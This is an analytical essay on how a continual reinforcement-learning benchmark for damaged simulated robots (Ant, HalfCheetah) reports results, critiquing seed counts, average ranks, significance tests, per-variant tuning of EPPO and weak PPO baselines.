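In the first set, a typical PPO run does about as well as EPPO_mean, which averaged 2,709, and two failed runs account for the whole gap between the two averages. In the second, PPO is unreliable throughout. Both sets are consistent with the published averages. Individual returns, or an interquartile mean like the one McCutcheon and colleagues report, would help distinguish them.

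The same few failures could affect several schemes at once, because Akgül and colleagues use seeds 1 to 15 in every scheme and all six Ant schemes begin with the same healthy robot. If the code is fully reproducible, a given PPO seed learns the same first gait in all six, so a poor first gait would lower six of the ten results.

Small numbers of seeds also make it hard to choose settings. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) gives an example from MountainCar, where a run scores about −130 if it solves the task and −200 if it fails. A test with three seeds happened to include two failures and averaged −178.6, while the same program averaged −144.9 with ten seeds. Akgül and colleagues chose EPPO's *κ* separately for each scheme, using the AULC of three additional seeds. For EPPO_ind on Ant with both back legs weakened, they selected 0.25, the largest value they tried. In the main experiment, that agent scored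 206 points below EPPO_mean, which has no bonus, so choosing *κ* from only three seeds may have led them to the wrong setting.

### The case for final return

Final return uses a fixed rule for which policies count. Researchers who instead report each run's best policy tend to pick policies that got lucky in evaluation. In *BiGym 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of household tasks for humanoid robots, the best of about 20 saved policies had success rates that were on average 5.5 to 13.6 percentage points higher, depending on the method, than the mean of the last five. The benchmark therefore uses the last-five mean, which the researchers chose in advance.

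The last policy is also the one an agent takes into the next task, so an agent that ran well halfway through a task but lost its gait by the end would start the next task with the worse gait. *ReBRAC-v2* (2026) points out that averaging several late policies is legitimate but measures performance over a stretch of training. In that study of learning from recorded data, the new method's overall advantage on one group of tasks did not depend on whether the last policy was scored or several late ones were averaged.

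Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, tested how far the last policy falls short of the best one. They trained PPO on seven tasks, including Ant and HalfCheetah, with 30 seeds each, and evaluated each policy over 500 episodes. Their accuracy score is

(return of chosen policy − lowest return so far) / (best return so far − lowest return so far)

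Splitting training into early, middle and late phases gave 21 combinations of task and phase. The last policy's median accuracy was at least 0.75 in 20 of them and below 0.25 in the other, Ant in the early phase.

An accuracy of 0.75 can still mean a substantial loss. If the lowest return is −500 and the best is 3,000, it corresponds to 2,125, which is 29% below the best. Echevarrieta and colleagues also found that a policy chosen through extra evaluation episodes beat the last policy in about two-thirds of comparisons. Still, the results support using the last policy once an agent has learned to walk. They support it less for the benchmark's first tasks, when the agent may still be learning.

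Averaging over severity can also be reasonable. A robot whose joints wear out gradually spends much of its working life partly weakened, so its average performance matters. For a robot that has to get home after a motor fails, the return at full paralysis matters far more than the average.

### What a fuller report would contain

The benchmark's evaluation schedule already supports several additional measures:

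| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Return at each severity | Average of the last five evaluations in each task |
| Worst case | Lowest of these task returns |
| Immediate drop | Return at the end of one task minus the return at the start of the next |
| Recovery time | Steps until two evaluations in a row reach 90% of a reference return |
| Falls | Share of episodes in which the robot falls |

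The last five evaluations span 80,000 steps, or about the final sixth of a task. Using all five would reduce the noise in the return at each severity. To find the worst case, researchers should average each task's return over seeds before picking the task with the lowest return. Picking the worst task separately for each seed would select unlucky evaluations and make every method look worse.

The evaluation at the start of each task measures how well the old gait copes with the change, so the immediate drop is the result of a fixed-policy test within a continual-learning experiment. AULC includes about 25 evaluations per task, so this one hardly affects the score.

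Recovery time must be measured against the same reference for all methods, such as a specialist's return. If each agent only had to reach 90% of its own final level, an agent that ended up with a poor gait would appear to recover quickly. Requiring two good evaluations in a row, as *Memory or a Clock?* also does, prevents one lucky result from counting as recovery. With evaluations 20,000 steps apart, recovery time can be measured only to within about 17 simulated minutes. Measuring faster recovery would require more frequent evaluations just after each change.

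Each robot needs its own definition of a fall. An Ant on its back can still be classed as healthy, so the fall count should also use the torso's orientation. For HalfCheetah, researchers could count the episodes in which the robot turns onto its back and record how often it gets up again.

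## What average rankings measure and what they hide

An average return combines points from robots with different bodies and reward formulas. Akgül and colleagues also report an average rank, which compares the methods on one variant at a time. The method with the highest score on a variant takes place 1, the next takes place 2, and so on. If *r*_ij is the place of method *j* on variant *i*, and there are *N* variants, the average rank is

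*R*_j = (1/*N*) × sum over *i* of *r*_ij

The second version of the preprint gives enough detail to repeat the calculation by hand. The next table shows the AULC for the four friction variants, with ranks in brackets.

| Variant | PPO | PFO | EPPO_mean | EPPO_cor | EPPO_ind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, friction falls | 2,355 (5) | 2,522 (3) | 2,504 (4) | 2,561 (2) | 2,614 (1) |
| HalfCheetah, friction falls | 2,495 (3) | 2,300 (5) | 2,432 (4) | 2,699 (2) | 2,866 (1) |
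| Ant, friction rises | 2,237 (5) | 2,485 (4) | 2,875 (2) | 2,944 (1) | 2,779 (3) |
| HalfCheetah, friction rises | 2,536 (4) | 1,809 (5) | 2,822 (3) | 3,645 (1) | 3,374 (2) |
| Average rank | 4.25 | 4.25 | 3.25 | 1.5 | 1.75 |

These match the published ranks, which are rounded to one decimal. With five methods, the places on each variant add up to 15, so one method can move up only if another moves down.

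### The case for ranks

Ranks can be averaged across robots whose scores are on different scales. Subtracting the 1,000-point healthy bonus from every Ant score would change the percentage gaps between methods but not their ranks. Ranking also prevents a robot from dominating the average just because its scores are more spread out. HalfCheetah accounts for about 63% of EPPO_ind's lead over PPO in final return under paralysis, but only 12 of the 30 places separating the two methods in rank, or 40%, which is the same as its share of the ten schemes.

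The simplest alternatives to an average rank, the mean and median score, have known weaknesses. A few outlier tasks can dominate a mean, and a median can be unaffected by failure on up to half of the tasks, according to an AIhub post by the team behind RLiable, a software library for evaluating reinforcement learning. In the paralysis results, EPPO_ind's median AULC over the ten schemes is about 2,734, and it would not change if the four lowest scores fell to zero. Its average rank, however, would probably get worse, because EPPO_ind would drop to last place on those four schemes.

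### Places without sizes

An average rank does not show how far apart two methods scored. EPPO_cor's AULC is 6 points above EPPO_ind's on Ant with a weakened front leg, and EPPO_mean's is 562 points above PPO's on HalfCheetah's cross-v2 scheme, but both gaps count as one place in the ranking.

Average ranks ignore the size of each win, which affects the comparison between PPO and PFO. On HalfCheetah's cross-v1 scheme, PFO leads PPO by 3 points and gains a place. On cross-v2 it trails by 574 points and loses a place, so the two results cancel in the average rank. Over all ten paralysis schemes, PFO is ahead on eight and has a clearly better average rank, 4.0 against 4.8. Its average AULC is only about 2% higher because it loses the other two by large margins.

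The ranks reflect even the gaps that the published tables treat as too small to matter. Akgül and colleagues underline any score within one standard error of the best. On Ant with falling friction, they underline PFO, EPPO_mean and EPPO_cor, which all score within 110 points of EPPO_ind, but the four methods are still ranked 1 to 4.

One remedy is to give such methods the average of the places they occupy, so that each of these four gets 2.5. Applying this rule to all four friction variants changes EPPO_ind's average rank from 1.75 to 2.25 and EPPO_mean's from 3.25 to 2.75. The gap between them shrinks from 1.5 places to 0.5, so the ranks provide much weaker evidence that EPPO_ind's exploration bonus helps on these floors. The cut-off of one standard error is arbitrary, as is counting a difference of a few points as a full place.

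Although ranking limits the influence of an unusual variant, a few failed runs can still lower a method's rank by several places, because the benchmark averages each method's 15 seeds before ranking the methods.

### Five more seeds

The first version of the preprint used 10 seeds per method, and the second used 15 and listed the same settings. The project page for the journal version, *EPPO*, keeps 15 seeds and adds continual backpropagation and PPO_DRND. The table compares the average ranks on AULC.

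| Method | Slippery: version 1 | Slippery: version 2 | Slippery: journal | Paralysis: version 1 | Paralysis: version 2 | Paralysis: journal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 4.3 | 4.3 | 5.3 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 5.9 |
| PFO | 3.8 | 4.3 | 5.0 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 5.2 |
| Continual backpropagation | – | – | 6.5 | – | – | 6.2 |
| PPO_DRND | – | – | 4.5 | – | – | 3.8 |
| EPPO_mean | 3.5 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
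| EPPO_cor | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| EPPO_ind | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

In all three sets of results, the EPPO variants rank ahead of the other methods, but the order within each group is less stable. On slippery floors, EPPO_ind ranks first in version 1 and EPPO_cor in version 2, although EPPO_cor has the higher average AULC in both. Under paralysis, PPO ranks above PFO in version 1 and well below it in version 2. The same reversal occurs for final return, where the average ranks are 3.9 for PPO and 4.3 for PFO in version 1, and 4.6 and 4.2 in version 2.

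If the first ten runs are the same in both versions, readers can work out how the five new seeds performed:

mean of the new five = 3 × mean of all 15 − 2 × mean of the first ten

On Ant with a weakened back leg, PPO's average AULC fell from 2,286 to 2,009 when the number of seeds increased from ten to fifteen, while PFO's rose from 2,141 to 2,259. The five new runs therefore averaged 1,455 for PPO (3 × 2,009 − 2 × 2,286) and 2,495 for PFO. PPO led by 145 points over the first ten seeds but trailed by 1,040 over the next five.

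The two published standard errors also imply a standard deviation of about 1,740 for PPO's new runs. Three runs near 2,730 and two near −455 would produce their mean and standard deviation. Other combinations would too, but two failed runs may have moved PPO from fourth place to last on this scheme.

PPO lost its lead over PFO on four schemes between the versions, all on Ant. PPO's new runs averaged about 1,510 over the six Ant schemes, compared with 2,252 for its first ten. On HalfCheetah, the new runs did better than the old ones on all four schemes, averaging 2,741 against 2,120. Ten seeds were clearly too few to settle which baseline ranks higher, and there is little reason to think 15 are enough.

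### The effect of adding methods

An average rank also depends on which other methods are included. In version 2, PPO and PFO tie with an average rank of 4.25 on slippery AULC. In the journal comparison, PPO's average rank is 5.3 and PFO's is 5.0, although their own results did not change. PFO now ranks higher despite its lower average score of 2,279, compared with 2,406 for PPO.

A new method moves an existing one down a place on each variant where the new method scores higher. With two new methods and four variants, an existing method can lose up to eight places in total. PPO lost four and PFO lost three, which broke the tie between them. This one-place difference comes from comparisons with the new methods, so it is not direct evidence about whether PPO or PFO adapts better to a change in friction.

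The choice of methods to compare also affects how bad a low rank looks. Three of the five methods in the preprint are versions of EPPO. If all three beat PPO on a variant, PPO can finish no higher than fourth, even though the three results largely repeat one finding about the shared critic. If the paralysis comparison included only PPO, PFO and EPPO_ind, their average ranks on AULC would be 2.8, 2.1 and 1.1. PPO would still be last, but its rank of 4.8 in the five-method comparison could be misread as losing to almost four distinct alternatives.

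The seven methods' ranks on each variant add up to 1 + 2 + … + 7 = 28, so their average ranks must also add up to 28, apart from rounding. The average ranks on the project page do so for AULC in both halves of the benchmark and for final return on slippery floors. For final return under paralysis, they are 5.8, 5.3, 6.4, 3.9, 3.9, 1.9 and 1.7, which add up to 28.9. An average over ten variants has at most one decimal place, so rounding cannot explain the difference and at least one entry must be wrong.

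EPPO_mean's 3.9 is the most likely mistake. Replacing it with 3.0 restores the sum, and the row above also contains 3.9, which suggests a copying error. If only one entry is wrong, it cannot be EPPO_cor's or EPPO_ind's. Lowering either by 0.9 would make its average rank better than its rank in the five-method comparison, and adding methods can never improve a method's rank.

Over all 14 variants, EPPO_ind has the best average rank, about 1.7 on both AULC and final return. The project page's summary gives EPPO an "average rank 1.5 across 10+ environments", which combines EPPO_cor's average rank on the four slippery variants with the number of variants in the full benchmark.

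### How large a difference in rank has to be

Even if all methods were equally good, chance would give them different average ranks. The Friedman test measures whether the observed ranks are further apart than chance would normally produce. With *k* methods and *N* variants, it calculates

*χ*² = 12*N* / (*k*(*k* + 1)) × ( sum over *j* of *R*_j² − *k*(*k* + 1)²/4 )

If all five methods had an average rank of 3, the squared ranks would add up to 45 and the result would be zero. The squared average ranks for slippery AULC add up to 52, so the result is 1.6 × (52 − 45) = 11.2. This is above the usual threshold for five methods, about 9.5 at a 5% risk of a false alarm, which indicates that the methods do not all perform alike. However, the threshold is only approximate for as few as four variants.

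A positive Friedman test does not identify which methods differ. The Nemenyi test, a common follow-up, calculates a critical difference, the smallest gap in average rank that counts as significant once it allows for all the pairs:

critical difference = *q* × √( *k*(*k* + 1) / (6*N*) )

The constant *q* is about 2.73 for five methods and 2.95 for seven, again at the 5% level.

| Comparison on AULC | Methods | Variants | Critical difference | Largest gap in average rank |
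|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery, version 2 | 5 | 4 | 3.05 | 2.75 |
| Paralysis, version 2 | 5 | 10 | 1.93 | 3.2 |
| Slippery, journal | 7 | 4 | 4.51 | 5.0 |
| Paralysis, journal | 7 | 10 | 2.85 | 4.5 |

In version 2, the average ranks under slippery conditions show no significant difference between any two methods. The same is true for final return, where the largest gap in average rank is 3.0. With only four variants, a method that always came first would differ significantly only from one with an average rank of at least 4.05. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the methods are equal.

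The ten paralysis schemes allow firmer conclusions. On AULC, the Nemenyi test finds significant differences between PPO and all three EPPO variants, and between PFO and both EPPO_cor and EPPO_ind, but finds none among the EPPO variants. On final return, PPO and EPPO_mean differ by 1.8 places in average rank, just short of the critical difference, so the ranks are weaker evidence that the critic helps on its own.

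The added methods also change the result of the significance test. In version 2, which compares five methods, the average ranks of PPO and EPPO_mean on paralysis AULC differ by 2.1, more than the 1.93 required for significance. In the journal comparison, which has seven methods, they differ by 2.8, but the required difference rises to 2.85, so the result is no longer significant even though the two methods' average scores are unchanged. PPO_DRND, the strongest baseline by average rank, is not significantly different from any EPPO variant in either half of the benchmark.

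A sign test uses only the two methods being compared, so no third method can affect the result. EPPO_mean has a higher AULC than PPO on all ten paralysis schemes. If each scheme were a fair coin toss, one or the other method would win all ten with a probability of 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.2%. Like average rankings, the sign test ignores the size of the gaps.

### Ten variants on two robots

The Friedman, Nemenyi and sign tests assume that each variant provides independent evidence, but the ten paralysis schemes use only two robots, and many weaken the same joints. The Ant's front left leg weakens in four of its six schemes. On HalfCheetah, the back foot weakens in two schemes and the front foot in the other two. The schemes also share seeds and a healthy first task, so a poor gait learned on that task can lower a method's results on several schemes.

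PPO's extra seeds suggest that this dependence is strong. Assuming the first ten runs are unchanged, the new runs were worse on all six Ant schemes and better on all four HalfCheetah schemes. Based on the published standard errors, the average gap of 742 points on Ant would be about 3.9 standard errors if the six schemes were independent, which would be very unlikely to arise by chance, but only about 1.6 if they were perfectly correlated.

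The number of independent results is therefore probably well below ten. If each robot counted as one result, the sign test would have only two results to work with. One method would win both by chance 50% of the time, so the result would not show that either method is better. In the Nemenyi test, the difference of 3.2 places between PPO and EPPO_ind would remain significant with four independent variants, where the critical difference is 3.05, but not with three, where it is 3.52.

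Testing more joint combinations on the same two robots would add less information than you might expect from their number. It would be better to use the same computing time to test Walker2d and Hopper, especially to find out whether EPPO's advantage extends to other bodies.

### Tuning for each variant

A rank compares methods as their researchers configured them. For each variant, Akgül and colleagues chose *κ*, the strength of EPPO's exploration bonus, from three values, testing each value with three seeds. Across 14 variants, that is 126 extra training runs each for EPPO_cor and EPPO_ind. The preprint does not report a similar search for PPO or PFO.

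Using separate seeds for tuning keeps a lucky tuning run out of the final scores, but each setting was still tested on the same robot and fault schedule it was chosen for. The selected *κ* values for EPPO_ind range from 0.01 to 0.25. *κ* cannot be tuned to a joint failure that is not known in advance, so the ranks reflect more favourable conditions than the benchmark is supposed to represent.

The preprint also seems to swap its two lists of candidate values. It gives 0.01, 0.1 and 0.25 for EPPO_cor and 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 for EPPO_ind. But the values chosen for EPPO_cor include 0.05, and those chosen for EPPO_ind include 0.25, each of which appears only in the other method's list. Anyone repeating the search would probably need to switch the two lists.

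EPPO_mean has no *κ* to tune, so tuning *κ* cannot explain why it beats PPO on every paralysis scheme. But it could explain part of the smaller gap between EPPO_mean and the other two variants, and that gap is the evidence for the bonus. Akgül and colleagues acknowledge that EPPO is sensitive to both *κ* and the weight on the critic's extra loss term, and that this sensitivity may matter more when conditions change.

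A fairer test would use one value of *κ* throughout, or choose it on nine paralysis schemes and test it on the tenth, repeating until every scheme had been left out once. The baselines should get the same number of tuning runs, which could vary the learning rate or how often PPO reuses each batch.

### The strength of the PPO baseline

Giving PPO those tuning runs could matter a great deal. *Proximal Policy Optimization Suffices for On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* attributes many reported improvements to weak PPO baselines. It traces PPO's instability to several settings that together determine how far the policy moves in one update. These settings are difficult to tune because changing one alters the best values for the rest. The paper proposes a rule that stops an update early, based on a comparison of trajectories from the old and new policies. The rule has one threshold, and PPO with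 this rule outperformed earlier policy-gradient methods on DeepMind's control tasks.

The PPO baseline in the 2025 benchmark may also be weak. The agent divides each batch of 2,048 steps into eight parts and goes through them ten times, making 80 small updates before it collects new data. How far the policy moves during those updates depends on the learning rate, the clipping range and the number of passes. The listed values are all common defaults, which may suit a healthy robot but change the policy too much or too little when a joint loses a quarter of its torque every 500,000 steps.

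There is other evidence that ordinary PPO can be improved without an evidential critic. *PPO+* (Kallel, Holgado-Alvarez and colleagues, 2026) modified the algorithm to follow its on-policy objective more closely, meaning that it learns from data that match the current policy. The modified version reached significantly better final performance than PPO on several difficult continuous-control tasks. Neither study shows how much a stronger PPO would gain with a paralysed joint, so the size of the effect in this benchmark is unknown.

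Average ranks can change sharply after a moderate improvement. Suppose better tuning raised PPO's AULC by 20% on every paralysis scheme and left the other methods unchanged. PPO's average rank would improve from 4.8 to 2.8, and it would come first on three of the six Ant schemes. EPPO_ind would have an average rank of 1.9, but the difference from PPO would not be significant under the Nemenyi test. EPPO_ind's average AULC would still be 268 points higher than PPO's, almost entirely because of its lead on HalfCheetah. The Ant results are close enough that how well PPO is tuned could decide the order.

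### Comparing individual runs

Significance tests can also directly compare two methods' results from individual seeds. *Reliable evaluation in reinforcement learning*, a set of lecture slides from UPMC in Paris, covers the assumptions of the common tests. Student's t-test assumes that both methods have the same variance, which is false when comparing two reinforcement-learning algorithms. Welch's t-test drops that assumption. The Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney test, which ranks the individual runs of two methods, assumes that both sets of results have the same shape and spread, which is also false according to the slides.

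A method can rank two places above another even when 15 seeds do not establish that its true mean is higher. On Ant with a weakened back leg, EPPO_mean ranks two places above PPO, with a mean AULC 446 points higher. PPO's variance is 16 times as large as EPPO_mean's. Welch's test, which allows for unequal variances, divides the gap in means by its standard error of 322 to give 1.39. If the two methods had the same true mean, a gap at least this large would occur about 18% of the time.

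Five methods form ten pairs, so testing every pair on all ten paralysis schemes takes 100 tests. Even if all the methods were equally good, about five of these tests would be expected to show a significant difference at the usual 5% level by chance.

The developers of RLiable recommend summaries that combine the runs without reducing each variant to a place. One is the probability of improvement, the chance that a random run of method X beats a random run of method Y on the same variant, averaged over the variants:

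P(X beats Y) = (1/*N*) × sum over *i* of P(*x*_i > *y*_i)

Here *x*_i and *y*_i are the scores of random runs on variant *i*, and a tie counts as half a win. With 15 seeds per method, each variant has 225 pairs of runs.

A 6-point gap in mean score between EPPO_cor and EPPO_ind counts for one place in the ranking, as does a 562-point gap between EPPO_mean and PPO. If the scores follow bell curves, the published means and standard errors can be used to estimate how often a random score from the method with the higher mean would beat one from the other method. The estimate is about 50% for the first pair and 69% for the second. An exact result would require the individual scores.

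EPPO_cor has a higher average AULC than PPO on all ten paralysis schemes. By the same estimate, a random EPPO_cor run beats a random PPO run about 71% of the time (65% on Ant and 80% on HalfCheetah). For someone who can train only one policy, EPPO_cor seems to offer a real but far from certain advantage. If a few failed PPO runs cause much of the gap in the averages, the true probability on Ant could be below 65%.

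Probability of improvement still does not measure how much better the winning run is. The interquartile mean takes the size of the scores into account, and would average the middle half, about 75 of the 150 pooled paralysis runs. Researchers would first have to put both robots on a common scale, for example with 0 for standing still and 1 for a specialist trained on the fault. Otherwise, high HalfCheetah scores would be discarded more often than typical Ant scores simply because of the reward formula. The interquartile mean also hides failures that affect fewer than a quarter of the runs, which is a serious drawback when judging whether a damaged robot is reliable.

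A performance profile keeps those failures visible. It shows, for every score *t*, the share of runs that exceed it:

*F*(*t*) = share of runs with a score above *t*

Suppose that at full paralysis, 90% of one method's runs reach half of the specialist's return, compared with 70% of another's, but only the second method has runs that match the specialist. Their performance profiles cross, and the better choice depends on whether avoiding occasional failures matters more than achieving the best possible gait. An average rank would put one method first and hide this trade-off.

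All of these summaries need a measure of uncertainty, such as a confidence interval from a stratified bootstrap. The bootstrap draws 15 runs at random from each variant's 15, allowing repeats, and recalculates the summary. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives the interval. The same procedure works for average ranks and would show how often PPO and PFO change places. According to UPMC, a bootstrap test makes no assumptions about the distributions but needs a large sample. If two of a variant's 15 runs failed, for example, about 12% of the resampled sets would contain no failures.

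Drawing runs independently on each variant would also make the interval too narrow if the same seeds do badly on several Ant schemes. Researchers could instead draw whole seeds, keeping each seed's results on all of that robot's schemes together. The journal comparison has seven methods, 14 variants and 15 seeds, so anyone could do these calculations if the 1,470 numbers for each score were published.
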